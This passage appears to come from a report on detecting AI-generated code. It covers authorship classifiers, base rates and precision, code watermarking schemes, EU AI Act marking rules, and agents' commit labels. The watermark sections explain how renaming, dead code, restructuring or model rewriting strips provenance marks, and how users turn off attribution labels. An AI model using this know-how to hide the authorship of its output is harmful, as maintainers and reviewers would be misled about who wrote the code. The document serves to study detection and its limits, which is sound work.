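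A commit usually changes only part of a file, so it provides less evidence of style than a whole file. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) took fragments of C++ from GitHub and used Git's record of who last changed each line to establish authorship. In one subset, 54% of the fragments were a single line long. Given one fragment, a classifier chose the right author from 106 candidates about 73% of the time. When the researchers averaged its outputs over at least 15 fragments from the same account, accuracy rose to 99%. This averaging relies on all the fragments having the same author, which isn't the case for an account whose owner writes some commits and has an agent write others.

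### Telling one agent from another

A person's coding style lasts for years. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on contest entries from 2012 and recognised 24 of 25 contestants in 2014. An agent's style can change with a single update to its model, its vendor's instructions or the user's settings, and thousands of people share that style. But an agent often writes the commit message and pull request description too, which gives investigators more of its prose to examine.

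*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of coding agents' work. OpenAI Codex accounted for 64.9% of them, GitHub Copilot for 14.8%, Devin for 14.4%, Cursor for 4.6% and Claude Code for 1.4%. Ghaleb calculated 41 features of the commits, descriptions, code and timing, and trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to identify the agent behind each pull request. The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 97.2%, which mostly reflects its performance on Codex because agents with more pull requests count for more. With the five agents weighted equally, F1 falls to about 89%. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin.

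The share of commits with multi-line messages was the most useful feature, with 44.7% of the total importance. How evenly a change was spread across files came next, with 10.1%. Features of the code itself, such as comment density, ranked lower.

The test included no human pull requests, which made it much easier. The classifier only had to choose among five products, each with its own templates and defaults, and always choosing "Codex" would have been right 65% of the time. A human category would cover thousands of people with different habits, including some who write much like an agent. This classifier would have attributed their pull requests to one of the five agents.

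### How much of the fingerprint was a label

Ghaleb (2026) later found in *AgenTag* that the most important feature, multi-line commit messages, had partly measured trailers, since adding a trailer to a one-line message makes it multi-line. In the raw text, 84% of Devin's commit messages and 55% of Copilot's had several lines. Without trailers and other markers, the figures were 28% and 2%. The original paper had also reported that Codex wrote extensive multi-line messages. This was a misreading of the feature's importance score, which shows how useful the feature is for identifying an agent but not whether high or low values indicate that agent. Codex's messages are in fact unusually short, with a median of 35 characters.

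For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed trailers, links to tools, vendors' templates and the tools' names from the text. A classifier given only the remaining text had a weighted F1 of 0.947, compared with 0.973 when the markers were left in. Most of what identifies the agents is therefore how they write. The exception is Claude Code, whose F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.446. The higher figure was partly circular, because AIDev had identified Claude Code's pull requests by their trailers.

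The code helped very little. On a more balanced sample, the classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.890 using descriptions and commit messages, but only 0.589 using the added code. By contrast, earlier research on human programmers had found code to be the main evidence. Ghaleb suggests that agents are optimised to produce conventional code and so differ mainly in how they describe it. The test may understate what code can contribute, because the classifier read at most 4,000 characters of it and used encoders not fine-tuned for the task.

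*AgenTag* also compared agents with people, using equal numbers of pull requests from each. The classifier had an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 from titles and descriptions alone. The score from titles and descriptions fell to 0.81 when Ghaleb trained and tested on different repositories, all of which contained both kinds of work. However, the "human" labels were unreliable. Of the 6,618 pull requests with that label in AIDev, 334 (5.0%) had explicit signs of AI help, such as a trailer naming a tool. The classifier's input excluded those signs, yet they appeared in 39% of the 87 "human" pull requests that it rated most likely to be an agent's. This is good evidence that the classifier detects real traces of AI use and that some of its apparent false positives are labelling errors.

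### Separating agents from people at a realistic base rate

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agent or Human?* whether a detector could identify individual agent commits when such commits are as common as they are in practice. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories over three 15-month periods: before AI coding assistants (from March 2020), after assistants but before agents (from September 2023), and after agents (from June 2025).

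The researchers identified Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by the accounts those agents commit from, and Claude Code by its co-author trailer. They left out Codex because neither method finds its commits. A commit counted as human if it had no recognised sign of AI help and did not come from a known bot. The researchers then masked the evidence they had used by deleting lines that contained attributions, generation notices, tool links or vendors' templates, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They always tested detectors on repositories absent from the training data.

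The main test used 2.7 million commits from the latest period, of which 5.9% were by agents. The best detector used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts. Its AUC was 0.859. At a threshold chosen on separate data, it detected 49.7% of the agent commits (TPR), and 33.2% of the commits it flagged were by agents (precision).

The FPR follows from these numbers. Solving the precision formula for F gives

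F = bT(1 − P) / ((1 − b)P)

where P is the precision. With b = 0.059, T = 0.497 and P = 0.332, F is 0.063, or about 6%. These are almost the same rates as those of the invented detector that illustrated base rates earlier. In round numbers, this one flagged 80,000 of 160,000 agent commits, and also 160,000 of 2.5 million human ones.

Some of those 160,000 may be from agents that left no signature, in which case the true precision is higher. But the detector may have missed other unsigned agent commits, which would make its true TPR lower. Horikawa and colleagues say the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

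Weighted F1 would have made the detectors look better than they were. The best one scored 0.919, but a program that called every commit human would have scored about 0.912. More powerful models didn't help much. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples. A classifier built on CodeBERT reached 0.852 from the commit messages alone, but its precision at the real base rate would have been only 17%.

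### Mostly the length of the message

In the typical repository, the median commit message had 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. No feature of the code differed as much. The TF-IDF detector had an AUC of 0.859 using the message alone, and adding the code did not change it. Using only the code, its AUC was 0.716.

The researchers also trained XGBoost on 32 features, which made it easier to see what mattered. Its AUC was 0.792, and it fell to 0.645 without the features of the message. A detector that knew only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached 0.789. (XGBoost did better, at 0.853, when the researchers kept features that largely duplicated one another, but they had dropped these to make the results interpretable.)

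To test for differences other than size, Horikawa and colleagues compared each agent commit with human commits from the same repository, programming language and month, with messages and changes of roughly similar size. The table gives XGBoost's AUC for this comparison, for all test commits, and for a version of XGBoost trained without commits from the agent being tested.

| Agent | Labelled commits | AUC, all test commits | AUC, commits of similar size | AUC, agent absent from training |
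|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.786 | 0.543 | 0.702 |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.824 | 0.692 | 0.706 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.879 | 0.655 | 0.898 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 0.853 | 0.675 | 0.921 |
| Devin | 75 | 0.904 | 0.703 | 0.893 |

For Claude Code, which made most of the agent commits, the detector did little better than guessing once size was roughly equal. TF-IDF scored 0.600. Length is still evidence, since agents write longer messages than most people. But it can't distinguish an agent from a person who explains every change at length, so a detector that relies on length will falsely flag such people more often than others.

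Copilot remained easier to recognise, perhaps partly because of traces left by the way its work enters a project. Many of its pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan", and its messages often contain co-author lines that remain after tool names are masked. When the researchers left both in, TF-IDF's AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. Masking only the obvious labels can therefore make a detector look much better than it is.

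### New agents and later months

Detectors will encounter agents released after they were trained. The table's last column suggests that they can still rank commits moderately well when the unseen agent is Claude Code or Copilot, and very well when it is one of the other three. However, the high figures for those three are based on few commits, and may be due to the training data including Claude Code, whose messages are also long. Vocabulary transferred much less well than length. When Claude Code was absent from training, TF-IDF's AUC for it was 0.524.

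Thresholds transferred worst. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, XGBoost flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct than a random choice. When Horikawa and colleagues reduced every agent's training data to the same amount, the AUCs barely changed, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the differences between agents.

Ghaleb also tested an easier task, which was whether a classifier could detect pull requests from agents it had not been trained on. The average AUC was 0.837, but the test included no human-written pull requests. Ghaleb considers this good enough to send pull requests for review, but not to decide who wrote them.

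A detector's performance can also change over time on agents it was trained to detect. Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and did not retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The share of Copilot messages with an "Initial plan" line also fell, from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, and later recovered, so the researchers suspect a change in templates. Training on more recent data didn't prevent the dip for Copilot, but it did help with Claude Code. In August 2026, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.631 for Claude Code when trained on June 2025 alone, and 0.801 when trained on every month up to July 2026.

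The detector did not change, but its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0% because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. Precision alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the detector was improving. The detector found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any of those months.

### Human commits have changed too

Between the first and last of the three periods, the median human commit message grew from 7 words to 9, and the median change from 16 lines to 21. Human commits also used standard prefixes such as "fix:" more often. Agents were easier to separate from older human commits than from current ones. When Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost against human commits from 2023 and 2024, its AUC was 0.841, but it was 0.792 against human commits from the same period as the agents.

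Research code shows similar changes. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers in *code_transformed*. In Python, the share of function names in snake case (words joined by underscores, as in `load_data`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The models they tested tend to use that style and longer names. But some of these trends began before language models were widely used, so the models can't fully explain the changes.

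Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found that names in newer GitHub repositories are more alike than those in older ones, and that variety fell markedly around 2023 and 2024 in several of the six languages they studied. Names also tend to be longer in repositories whose commits mention AI tools. Local habits have survived in five of the languages, however, where repositories resembled each other more when their owners were close in the network of collaborators.

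Neither study can distinguish people who have picked up a model's habits from people who have let a model write the code, and both behaviors make detection harder.

### Why 97% and 33% are compatible

The 97.2% in Ghaleb's first study and the 33.2% in *Agent or Human?* measure performance on different tasks. Every pull request in Ghaleb's study came from an agent, so the classifier only had to identify which agent. It could use the title, the description and often several commits, some of which were still labelled. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa and colleagues' detector had only one masked commit from an unfamiliar repository to work from, and human commits outnumbered agent commits by 16 to 1.

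*AgenTag* distinguishes agents from people with an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of pull requests from each. If both kinds of error are equally common, that corresponds to a TPR of 89% and an FPR of 11%. At a base rate of 5.9%, those rates would give a precision of about 34%, almost exactly what Horikawa and colleagues measured. Whole pull requests still seem easier to classify than single commits, with a TPR of 89% compared with 49.7%.

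### Ordering work for review

A detector like this can still save a reviewer time. Among the 1% of commits with the highest XGBoost scores in Horikawa and colleagues' study, 31.6% were by agents. A reviewer who read the 100 highest-scoring commits out of 10,000 would therefore find about 32 by agents, compared with about 6 in a random 100. The other 95% of agent commits would remain unread, so this method can find examples but can't show that a project is free of agents' work. Researchers can also use the scores to find mislabelled items in their own data, as *AgenTag* did.

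The same scores are not a sound basis for a finding against a person. About two in three flags were wrong according to the labels, and further flags on the same person's commits add less evidence than they seem to. Pooling fragments worked for Dauber and colleagues because a programmer's habits persist from one fragment to the next. For the same reason, a detector that wrongly attributes one long, careful message to an agent will probably do the same with that person's later messages.

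The evidence is weaker still for the code behind a typical machine learning paper. Horikawa and colleagues included only repositories created before the end of March 2020, with at least 400 commits in each period. These criteria exclude nearly all code released with recent papers. A few people may have written that code in a few months and uploaded it in a handful of commits.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that a detector could not have settled. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no agent's signature. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocomplete. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the public record does not establish who was right.

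## Watermarks in generated code

Watermarks for code come in two main kinds. Some influence which tokens a model picks while generating code. Others change finished code by replacing some constructions with equivalent ones.

### Counting green tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known token-level scheme in 2023. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, later tested it on code. Each time the model is about to write a token, the software around it does three things:

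1. It feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a random-looking number that is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, and lets the model draw the next token as usual. Red tokens are still possible, but less likely.

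To check a file, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. The count becomes a score:

z = (G − gT) / √(g(1 − g)T)

Here T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Unmarked code should have about gT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count.

Suppose g is 0.5 and 130 of a file's 200 tokens are green. Unmarked code would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. About one unmarked file in 90,000 would score that high by chance. Suresh and colleagues flagged code with a z above 3, which should happen by chance in about one in 740 unmarked files.

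Watermarks are hard to detect in short code because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, T. If 65% of the tokens are green, 100 tokens give a z-score of 3.0 and 50 tokens give 2.1. The functions in Suresh and colleagues' test averaged about 100 tokens, and the detector caught fewer than 30% of them. Pooling three functions at a time raised the true positive rate above 70%.

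Mixed authorship makes detection harder with watermarks, as it does with classifiers. If someone pastes the 200 marked tokens into a file with 1,800 handwritten ones, z for the whole file falls to about 1.3. The checker could test shorter stretches instead, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold would have to rise.

### What editing does to the count

If someone changes a third of the 200 tokens at random, a token is certain to keep its original colour only if neither it nor the preceding token has changed, because each list depends on the preceding token. The chance of that is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The remaining tokens are green half the time, as in unmarked code. The surplus of 30 green tokens therefore shrinks to about 13, and the expected z is 13.3/7.07, or about 1.9. Unmarked human code has a z at least that high about 3% of the time.

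This calculation assumes that each change swaps one token for another, that the changes are independent of each other and of the tokens' colours, and that every new token has an even chance of being green. The 3% also assumes that the colours of tokens in human code are independent, which is doubtful because code is repetitive. If a full stop follows `self` 30 times in a file, it has the same colour each time, so one chance outcome counts 30 times. A checker can avoid this by counting each distinct pair of tokens once, but that leaves fewer tokens to count.

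A scheme called Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text. Changing a token then affects only that token's colour, so 20 of the 30 surplus green tokens should survive and z should be about 2.8. Unigram should therefore withstand editing better, but Suresh and colleagues found the opposite for code. They watermarked Python functions written by Llama-7B, an early open model, and made five automatic edits to each. The table gives the TPR.

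| Edits | Lists that depend on the preceding token | One fixed list (Unigram) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Renaming variables | 57% | 20% |
| Adding code that does nothing | 38% | 1% |
| Mixed | 34% | 14% |

Repetition may also explain this. With one fixed green list, a variable name on the list counts as green every time it appears, so renaming the variable can remove all of that evidence at once.

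Repetition may also have raised the false positive rate (FPR). The formula predicts an FPR of about 0.13% at a threshold of 3, but the scheme with changing lists had an FPR of 6% in two of the tests, both of which involved inserting several statements with the same pattern. A watermark's calculated error rate is reliable only if the independence assumption holds, so users should still check that rate on real human-written code.

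### Little freedom to choose

Kirchenbauer's scheme works best where the model could reasonably write many different tokens. Syntax often leaves only one. If the green tokens have a combined probability q before the software raises their scores, their probability afterwards is

q′ = qe^δ / (qe^δ + 1 − q)

With δ = 2, a value Suresh and colleagues used, the chance of a green token rises from 50% (q = 0.5) to 88%. But if the colon after `else` in Python is red and the model gives it a probability of 99%, the green alternatives together rise only from 1% to about 7%. The model still writes the colon 93% of the time, which weakens the evidence for the watermark. The other 7% of the time it writes something else, which will often break the program.

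If a function contained 50 forced red tokens like this one, the model would replace 3.5 of them on average, compared with 0.5 without the watermark. Forced green tokens are harmless, but they are not evidence of a watermark because a person would have written them too.

SWEET, a scheme from 2023, leaves the forced positions alone. It measures the *entropy* of the model's prediction at each position:

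H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. H is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when the model has a real choice. SWEET favours green tokens only where H exceeds a threshold, and its checker counts only those positions.

Counting only the tokens that the model was free to choose can make the watermark much easier to detect. Suppose that 60 of 200 tokens are free choices and that 88% of those, about 53, are green. The other 140 tokens are forced, and half of them are green. The z-score is about 3.2 when all 200 tokens are counted and about 5.9 when only the 60 are.

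The checker has to run a language model over the code again to find which positions to count, which Suresh and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. SWEET also still breaks some programs. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller share of programs passed their tests with SWEET than with three methods that mark finished code, and the gap was wider on harder problems. They point out that a change to one token can disrupt everything the model writes after it. They also doubt that one fixed entropy threshold suits both simple and complex code.

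### Putting a message in the tokens

The schemes described so far only detect whether code carries a watermark. A *multi-bit* watermark also carries a short message, such as a number for the model or the customer. The message has to fit into the same few free choices, and some versions make the code much less likely to work. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) tested four earlier methods on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with tests. Without a watermark, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 34.8% of the tasks. With an eight-bit message, it solved between 2.4% and 16.5%, depending on the method.

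SynMark, the paper's own method, reduces the damage by weakening the watermark's bias at some positions where the model's most likely token is a keyword, an operator or formatting, so that this token remains the most likely. With SynMark, DeepSeek-Coder solved 27.0% of the tasks, still more than a fifth fewer than without a watermark. The loss was smaller on the two other models, from 40.2% to 37.0% on OpenCoder and from 22.0% to 19.7% on CodeLlama.

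SynMark is also designed to survive renaming. It divides the eight bits into four pairs, and each token the model writes helps encode one pair. In earlier methods, the tokens just before a given token typically determine which pair it encodes, so renaming a variable scrambles the assignment. SynMark makes the assignment with a small network trained to give the same output for different versions of the same code, so the assignment depends less on particular names.

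### Choosing between equivalent constructions

The second family of watermarks is added to finished code. A programmer can write `total += x` or `total = total + x`, use a `for` loop or a `while` loop, and call a variable almost anything. Each choice can encode part of a message without changing what the program does. Whoever adds the watermark can then run the program's tests and discard any version that fails.

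SrcMarker encodes its message in both syntax and variable names, using trained neural networks to choose the changes and to read the message back. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, it encodes the bits 0011 in a function that adds up the even numbers at even positions in a list. SrcMarker renamed the parameter `arr` to `SUPPLEMENT`, put the other variable names in capitals and wrote out `+=` in full. The function works as before, but a reviewer would probably wonder about the names.

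*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make the changes, which avoids training a network. The four-bit version has four groups of changes, which affect names, loops, arithmetic and the organisation of the code. Roughly speaking, each group carries one bit, and the model makes a change from that group if the bit is 1 and none if it is 0. To read the message, the software searches a stored collection of originals for the program most similar to the watermarked code, and a language model identifies the changes between them.

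That last step makes CLASP awkward to use as evidence of AI authorship. The operator of a coding assistant would have to keep the original of everything the assistant wrote. A close match with a stored original would already be good evidence of where the code came from, so the watermark would mainly help to show which copy it was. Someone who later changes a loop for ordinary reasons may also turn a 0 into a 1, creating a false bit.

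### How much of the message survives

The table shows the share of message bits each method recovered, compared with 50% for guessing. The Python and Java results come from different studies, so the fairest comparison is between CLASP and SrcMarker, which Xu and colleagues tested on the same Java tasks.

| Method and language | Unedited | Variables renamed | Restructured | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
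| SynMark, Python | 80.3% | 77.6% | 64.2% | not tested |
| RoCoMark, Python | 97.4% | not reported | not reported | 75.3% |
| CLASP, Java | 99.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 76.9% |
| SrcMarker, Java | 99.4% | 56.6% | 78.6% | 50.1% |

SynMark's results are for OpenCoder, and its renaming figure is an average over different shares of renamed variables. The Java renaming figure is for code with every variable renamed, and the Java restructuring figure is for code with up to three random changes per program.

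Bit recovery makes the results look better than they are, because a message with one wrong bit may identify the wrong customer. If the errors were independent, SynMark would recover all eight bits from about 17% of unedited programs and 3% of restructured ones. The restructuring used the same kinds of change as SynMark's training, and other kinds may cause more errors. Xu and colleagues tested SynMark only on code that they expected to carry a message, so their results don't show how well it would distinguish marked code from unmarked code.

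Rewriting marked code with a model rarely breaks it. In the CLASP study, 99.3% of the marked Java programs passed their tests, and 99.2% still passed after GPT-4o rewrote them. Automatic edits broke more programs, with 87.3% passing after renaming and 82.3% after restructuring. GPT-4o's rewriting also removed SrcMarker's message, leaving recovery no better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues designed RoCoMark to withstand rewriting. They trained it on code that a language model had rewritten, using stronger rewriting instructions in later rounds, so that it would learn which features tend to survive. At least 99.7% of watermarked programs passed their tests before being rewritten. To test the watermark, they had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) rewrite watermarked programs, and kept only the versions that still worked. The average AUC for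 distinguishing these versions from unmarked originals was 0.742.

The elaborate training raised RoCoMark's AUC only modestly on programs rewritten by MiMo, from 0.706 to 0.741, compared with 0.695 for SrcMarker. At the study's threshold, RoCoMark caught 46.4% of the rewritten programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked originals. If marked and rewritten programs made up 6% of a collection, precision would be about 39%, hardly better than that of the commit detectors.

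The false alarms are largely due to the short message. RoCoMark flags a program when all four bits match, and four random bits match one time in 16. Eight bits would match by chance only one time in 256, but a longer message is harder to recover. Bit recovery from unedited code fell from 97.4% with four bits to 91.2% with eight.

An example from Zhang and colleagues gives another reason to treat these figures with caution. RoCoMark's message survived rewriting by DeepSeek because a `while` loop survived, but DeepSeek also turned the `for` loops in the two competing versions into `while` loops. The mark may therefore have survived because DeepSeek tends to write `while` loops. The researchers measured false positives only on original human code, and unmarked code rewritten by a model might contain some messages more often than chance would predict.

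The damage to a watermark also depends on which model rewrites the code. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged RoCoMark's message more than GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. *SWaRL* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.819 and 0.884 for its own watermark after rewriting, on one set of Python tasks, but the rewriters were small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might remove more of the watermark.

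### A limit on what any watermark can withstand

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermarking scheme can be strong. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output noticeably worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to almost any other good output. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the scheme works.

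Code meets the first assumption unusually well, because tests can show whether a program still works. Whether it meets the second depends on how many good versions of the program exist. A short function with only one sensible form may not meet it, but such a function can't carry a watermark either.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) makes a related argument about marks added to finished code. A capable model that rewrites a program chooses its own names, operators and structure, so a mark that depends on those choices should not survive. In the paper's test, the mark survived 32.8% of rewrites by GPT-3.5-turbo, which the paper attributes to the model rewriting the code incompletely. The results for CLASP and RoCoMark suggest that the argument is a little too strong, since newer models also left part of the message in place, although what remained was too weak to identify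 most individual programs reliably.

Watermarks can still help detect code from people who aren't trying to remove them. Someone who pastes a long function from a chatbot into a project without editing it would leave a well-made watermark intact.

### Who has to cooperate

A token-level watermark exists only if the operator of the model adds it during generation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose trained weights are public, can leave that step out. *SynMark* relies on this to compare the same three open models with and without a watermark. Watermarks applied to finished code also require someone to run the marking step. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

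The operator also controls who can check for the watermark. If it keeps the key secret, a maintainer or a conference has to ask it, and every other operator, about each suspicious file. If it shares the key, more people can check, but any of them could also add the watermark to code that a person wrote.

A token-level mark in a long, unedited file can be stronger evidence than any classifier's output. It also points to a particular operator, whereas the best classifier in *AICD Bench* was poor at identifying even the model family.

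The measurements above all come from research prototypes, so they don't show whether any commercial coding tool currently watermarks its code. Several tools add visible labels to commits, which are much easier to read and delete than watermarks.

### The duty to mark output in EU law

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then have until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

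Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July exclude source code from this duty. The exclusion covers anything in a programming, scripting or configuration language that a computer is meant to run or interpret, including comments that form an integral part of it. The Commission reasons that Article 50(2) protects people from deception and manipulation, so it doesn't target content that people aren't meant to interpret or act on. This reasoning fits poorly with open-source projects and research groups, where people read code closely and sometimes care who wrote it. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes, so a court could take a different view.

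The accompanying voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply with Article 50, so it creates no separate duty for output that the article doesn't cover. An early draft, which an Italian legal site posted as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), did ask for suggestions on how to mark AI-generated software code.

Conventus Law, commenting on draft guidelines, read the exclusion as covering comments inside a program but not a separate README file or explanation written by the same tool. William Fry, another law firm, reached a similar view but called the exact boundary uncertain. On that reading, a provider would have to mark a model's written experiment plan or paper draft as it would any other text.

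Commit messages would probably not need a watermark even if they counted as ordinary text. According to Orrick, the code of practice requires an invisible watermark in free-form text only above 200 tokens. The median message from Claude Code in Horikawa and colleagues' study had 73 words, which is usually well under 200 tokens. Most commit messages, the evidence that best separated agents from people in that study, would therefore remain unmarked.

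Outsiders may not be able to check free-form text for the marks that providers add. The code of practice lets providers restrict the detection tool to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, because marks in free-form text are less reliable than marks in other media. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, so a paper that a person wrote and a model proofread need not carry a mark.

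## Attribution labels added by coding tools

Many coding agents add a label with their own name to the commit, the pull request or both. An investigator who finds such a label doesn't have to infer AI use from style, and the label usually names the product, which classifiers struggle to identify. But labels differ between tools, users can turn them off, and Git doesn't check whether they are true.

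### How a label arises

Some agents open pull requests from their own GitHub accounts, as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent does from @copilot. The account shows which agent did the work, but not who asked for it. Until June 2026, GitHub's automatically generated release notes credited only @copilot for these pull requests. According to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), they now also name the developer who gave Copilot the task.

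More often, an agent commits under the developer's name and adds itself as a co-author, as CodeHelper did in Dana Reyes's commit. Some agents also add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code". Anthropic's Claude Code adds both by default, according to brewpirate's guide to its settings. Its co-author line names the model that made the commit, as the blog VelvetShark points out, so the line is evidence of the model as well as the product. Copilot can run models from several companies, but *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes that its traces don't show which one a developer used.

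Agents also leave traces in pull requests. Each pull request comes from a *branch*, a separate line of work within the project, and many agents start the branch name with their own name, as in `codex/` or `copilot/`. Some also add a label, which GitHub displays beside the pull request's title.

Configuration files are weaker evidence. Developers write instructions for agents in files such as `CLAUDE.md` and keep settings in folders such as `.cursor/`. These files show that someone prepared the project for an agent, but the agent may not have written any of the code. They also don't always identify the tool. `AGENTS.md` was originally the instruction file for OpenAI's Codex, but dozens of agents now read it.

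A few traces are evidence of who made the decisions, which is otherwise very hard to establish. If a developer assigns an agent an *issue*, a written task or bug report on GitHub, the issue's text serves as the agent's instructions. Comments on the pull request may show what the developer asked the agent to change. Instruction files sometimes contain detailed plans, although Robbes and colleagues found that agents often write these files themselves. Most commits have no record of the original prompt or of how closely someone supervised the agent or edited its work.

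### Which tools leave which traces

Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for these traces on 20 October 2025. The table gives the approximate number of matches for the most common pattern of each kind. A dash means they listed no pattern with more than 250 matches.

| Tool | Author or co-author of commits | Branch names | Pull request labels | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million | 20,700 | – | 141,000 |
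| Codex | 305 | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 3,300 |
| Copilot | 190,000 | 338,000 | – | 45,300 |
| Cursor | 206,000 | 209,000 | – | 98,300 |
| Devin | 14,800 | 49,800 | – | – |

These search results may include false matches, and one pull request can match in two columns, but the differences are far too large for these problems to explain. A search of pull requests would put Codex first, while a search of commit authors would find almost nothing by Codex and would rank Claude Code far ahead of every other tool. Horikawa and colleagues therefore had to leave Codex out of their study of commits.

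The patterns also change quickly. Cursor moved its instructions from a single file to a folder, and Claude Code's workflow didn't include pull requests until late September 2025. A count that uses last year's patterns may therefore show a decline in a tool's use when only its labels have changed.

### Who can change or remove a label

The person who runs an agent has the most control over its labels. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?* that users can switch off every label that agents put in commits. Codex users can also change the prefix of its branch names, and Claude Code users can replace its standard text with their own wording, which a search for "Claude" might not find. The coding tool Crush used to have an on-off setting for its co-author line. In *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*, Amolith replaced this setting with a choice of trailer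 styles, including no trailer.

Some users leave the settings alone and tell the agent in the instruction file never to sign commits. Others let the agent edit the files and then commit the changes themselves. Maintainers can also erase labels when they squash a pull request, often without meaning to.

An investigator can learn from a project's history that a team turned off labels through a shared settings file, but the project contains no record if one developer turned them off in a settings file in their home folder. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, a file in the home folder applies to all of that user's projects on that computer and to nobody else's, while a file in the project folder reaches teammates only if someone commits it.

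Some labels link to much more detailed records. Codex's pull requests can include a link to a log of the prompts, replies and commands behind the change, but the log is on OpenAI's servers and only people with access can open it. Claude Code adds a link to the session when people use it on the web or by remote control, though they can turn this off in the settings. For outsiders, these links are mostly evidence that a fuller record existed.

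### What searches for labels have found

*Agentic Much?* ran the broadest search, using 196 patterns to detect 63 agents, up from just over 50 agents in earlier work. Of these, 93 match files, 79 match authors or co-authors, 20 match branch names and 4 match pull request labels. Robbes and colleagues applied the patterns to 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026 and estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% had adopted coding agents.

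They also checked about 400 matches of each kind by hand. Of the 397 commits that still existed, 370 clearly involved an agent, 8 were false matches and 19 were borderline, mostly small fixes from code review tools. Only one of 398 pull requests was a false match. This precision is far higher than that of the best classifier in *Agent or Human?*, and the researchers achieved it by dropping ambiguous patterns such as `CONVENTIONS.md`, a filename recommended for instructions to the agent Aider but also used by many projects for advice to people.

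*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) compares software tests written by agents with those written by people. The study started with 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. Of more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, 48,563 (about 4%) had an agent as author or co-author. These commits came from 1,219 of the repositories.

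*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 repositories for configuration files for five AI coding tools and found them in 4,738. It then searched the full commit histories of those 4,738 repositories for agents' names in the author fields, the trailers and the rest of the message, and found 148,519 such commits in 3,392 repositories. The monthly number of these commits rose from almost none in early 2025 to more than 40,000 in March 2026.

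### How far to trust a match

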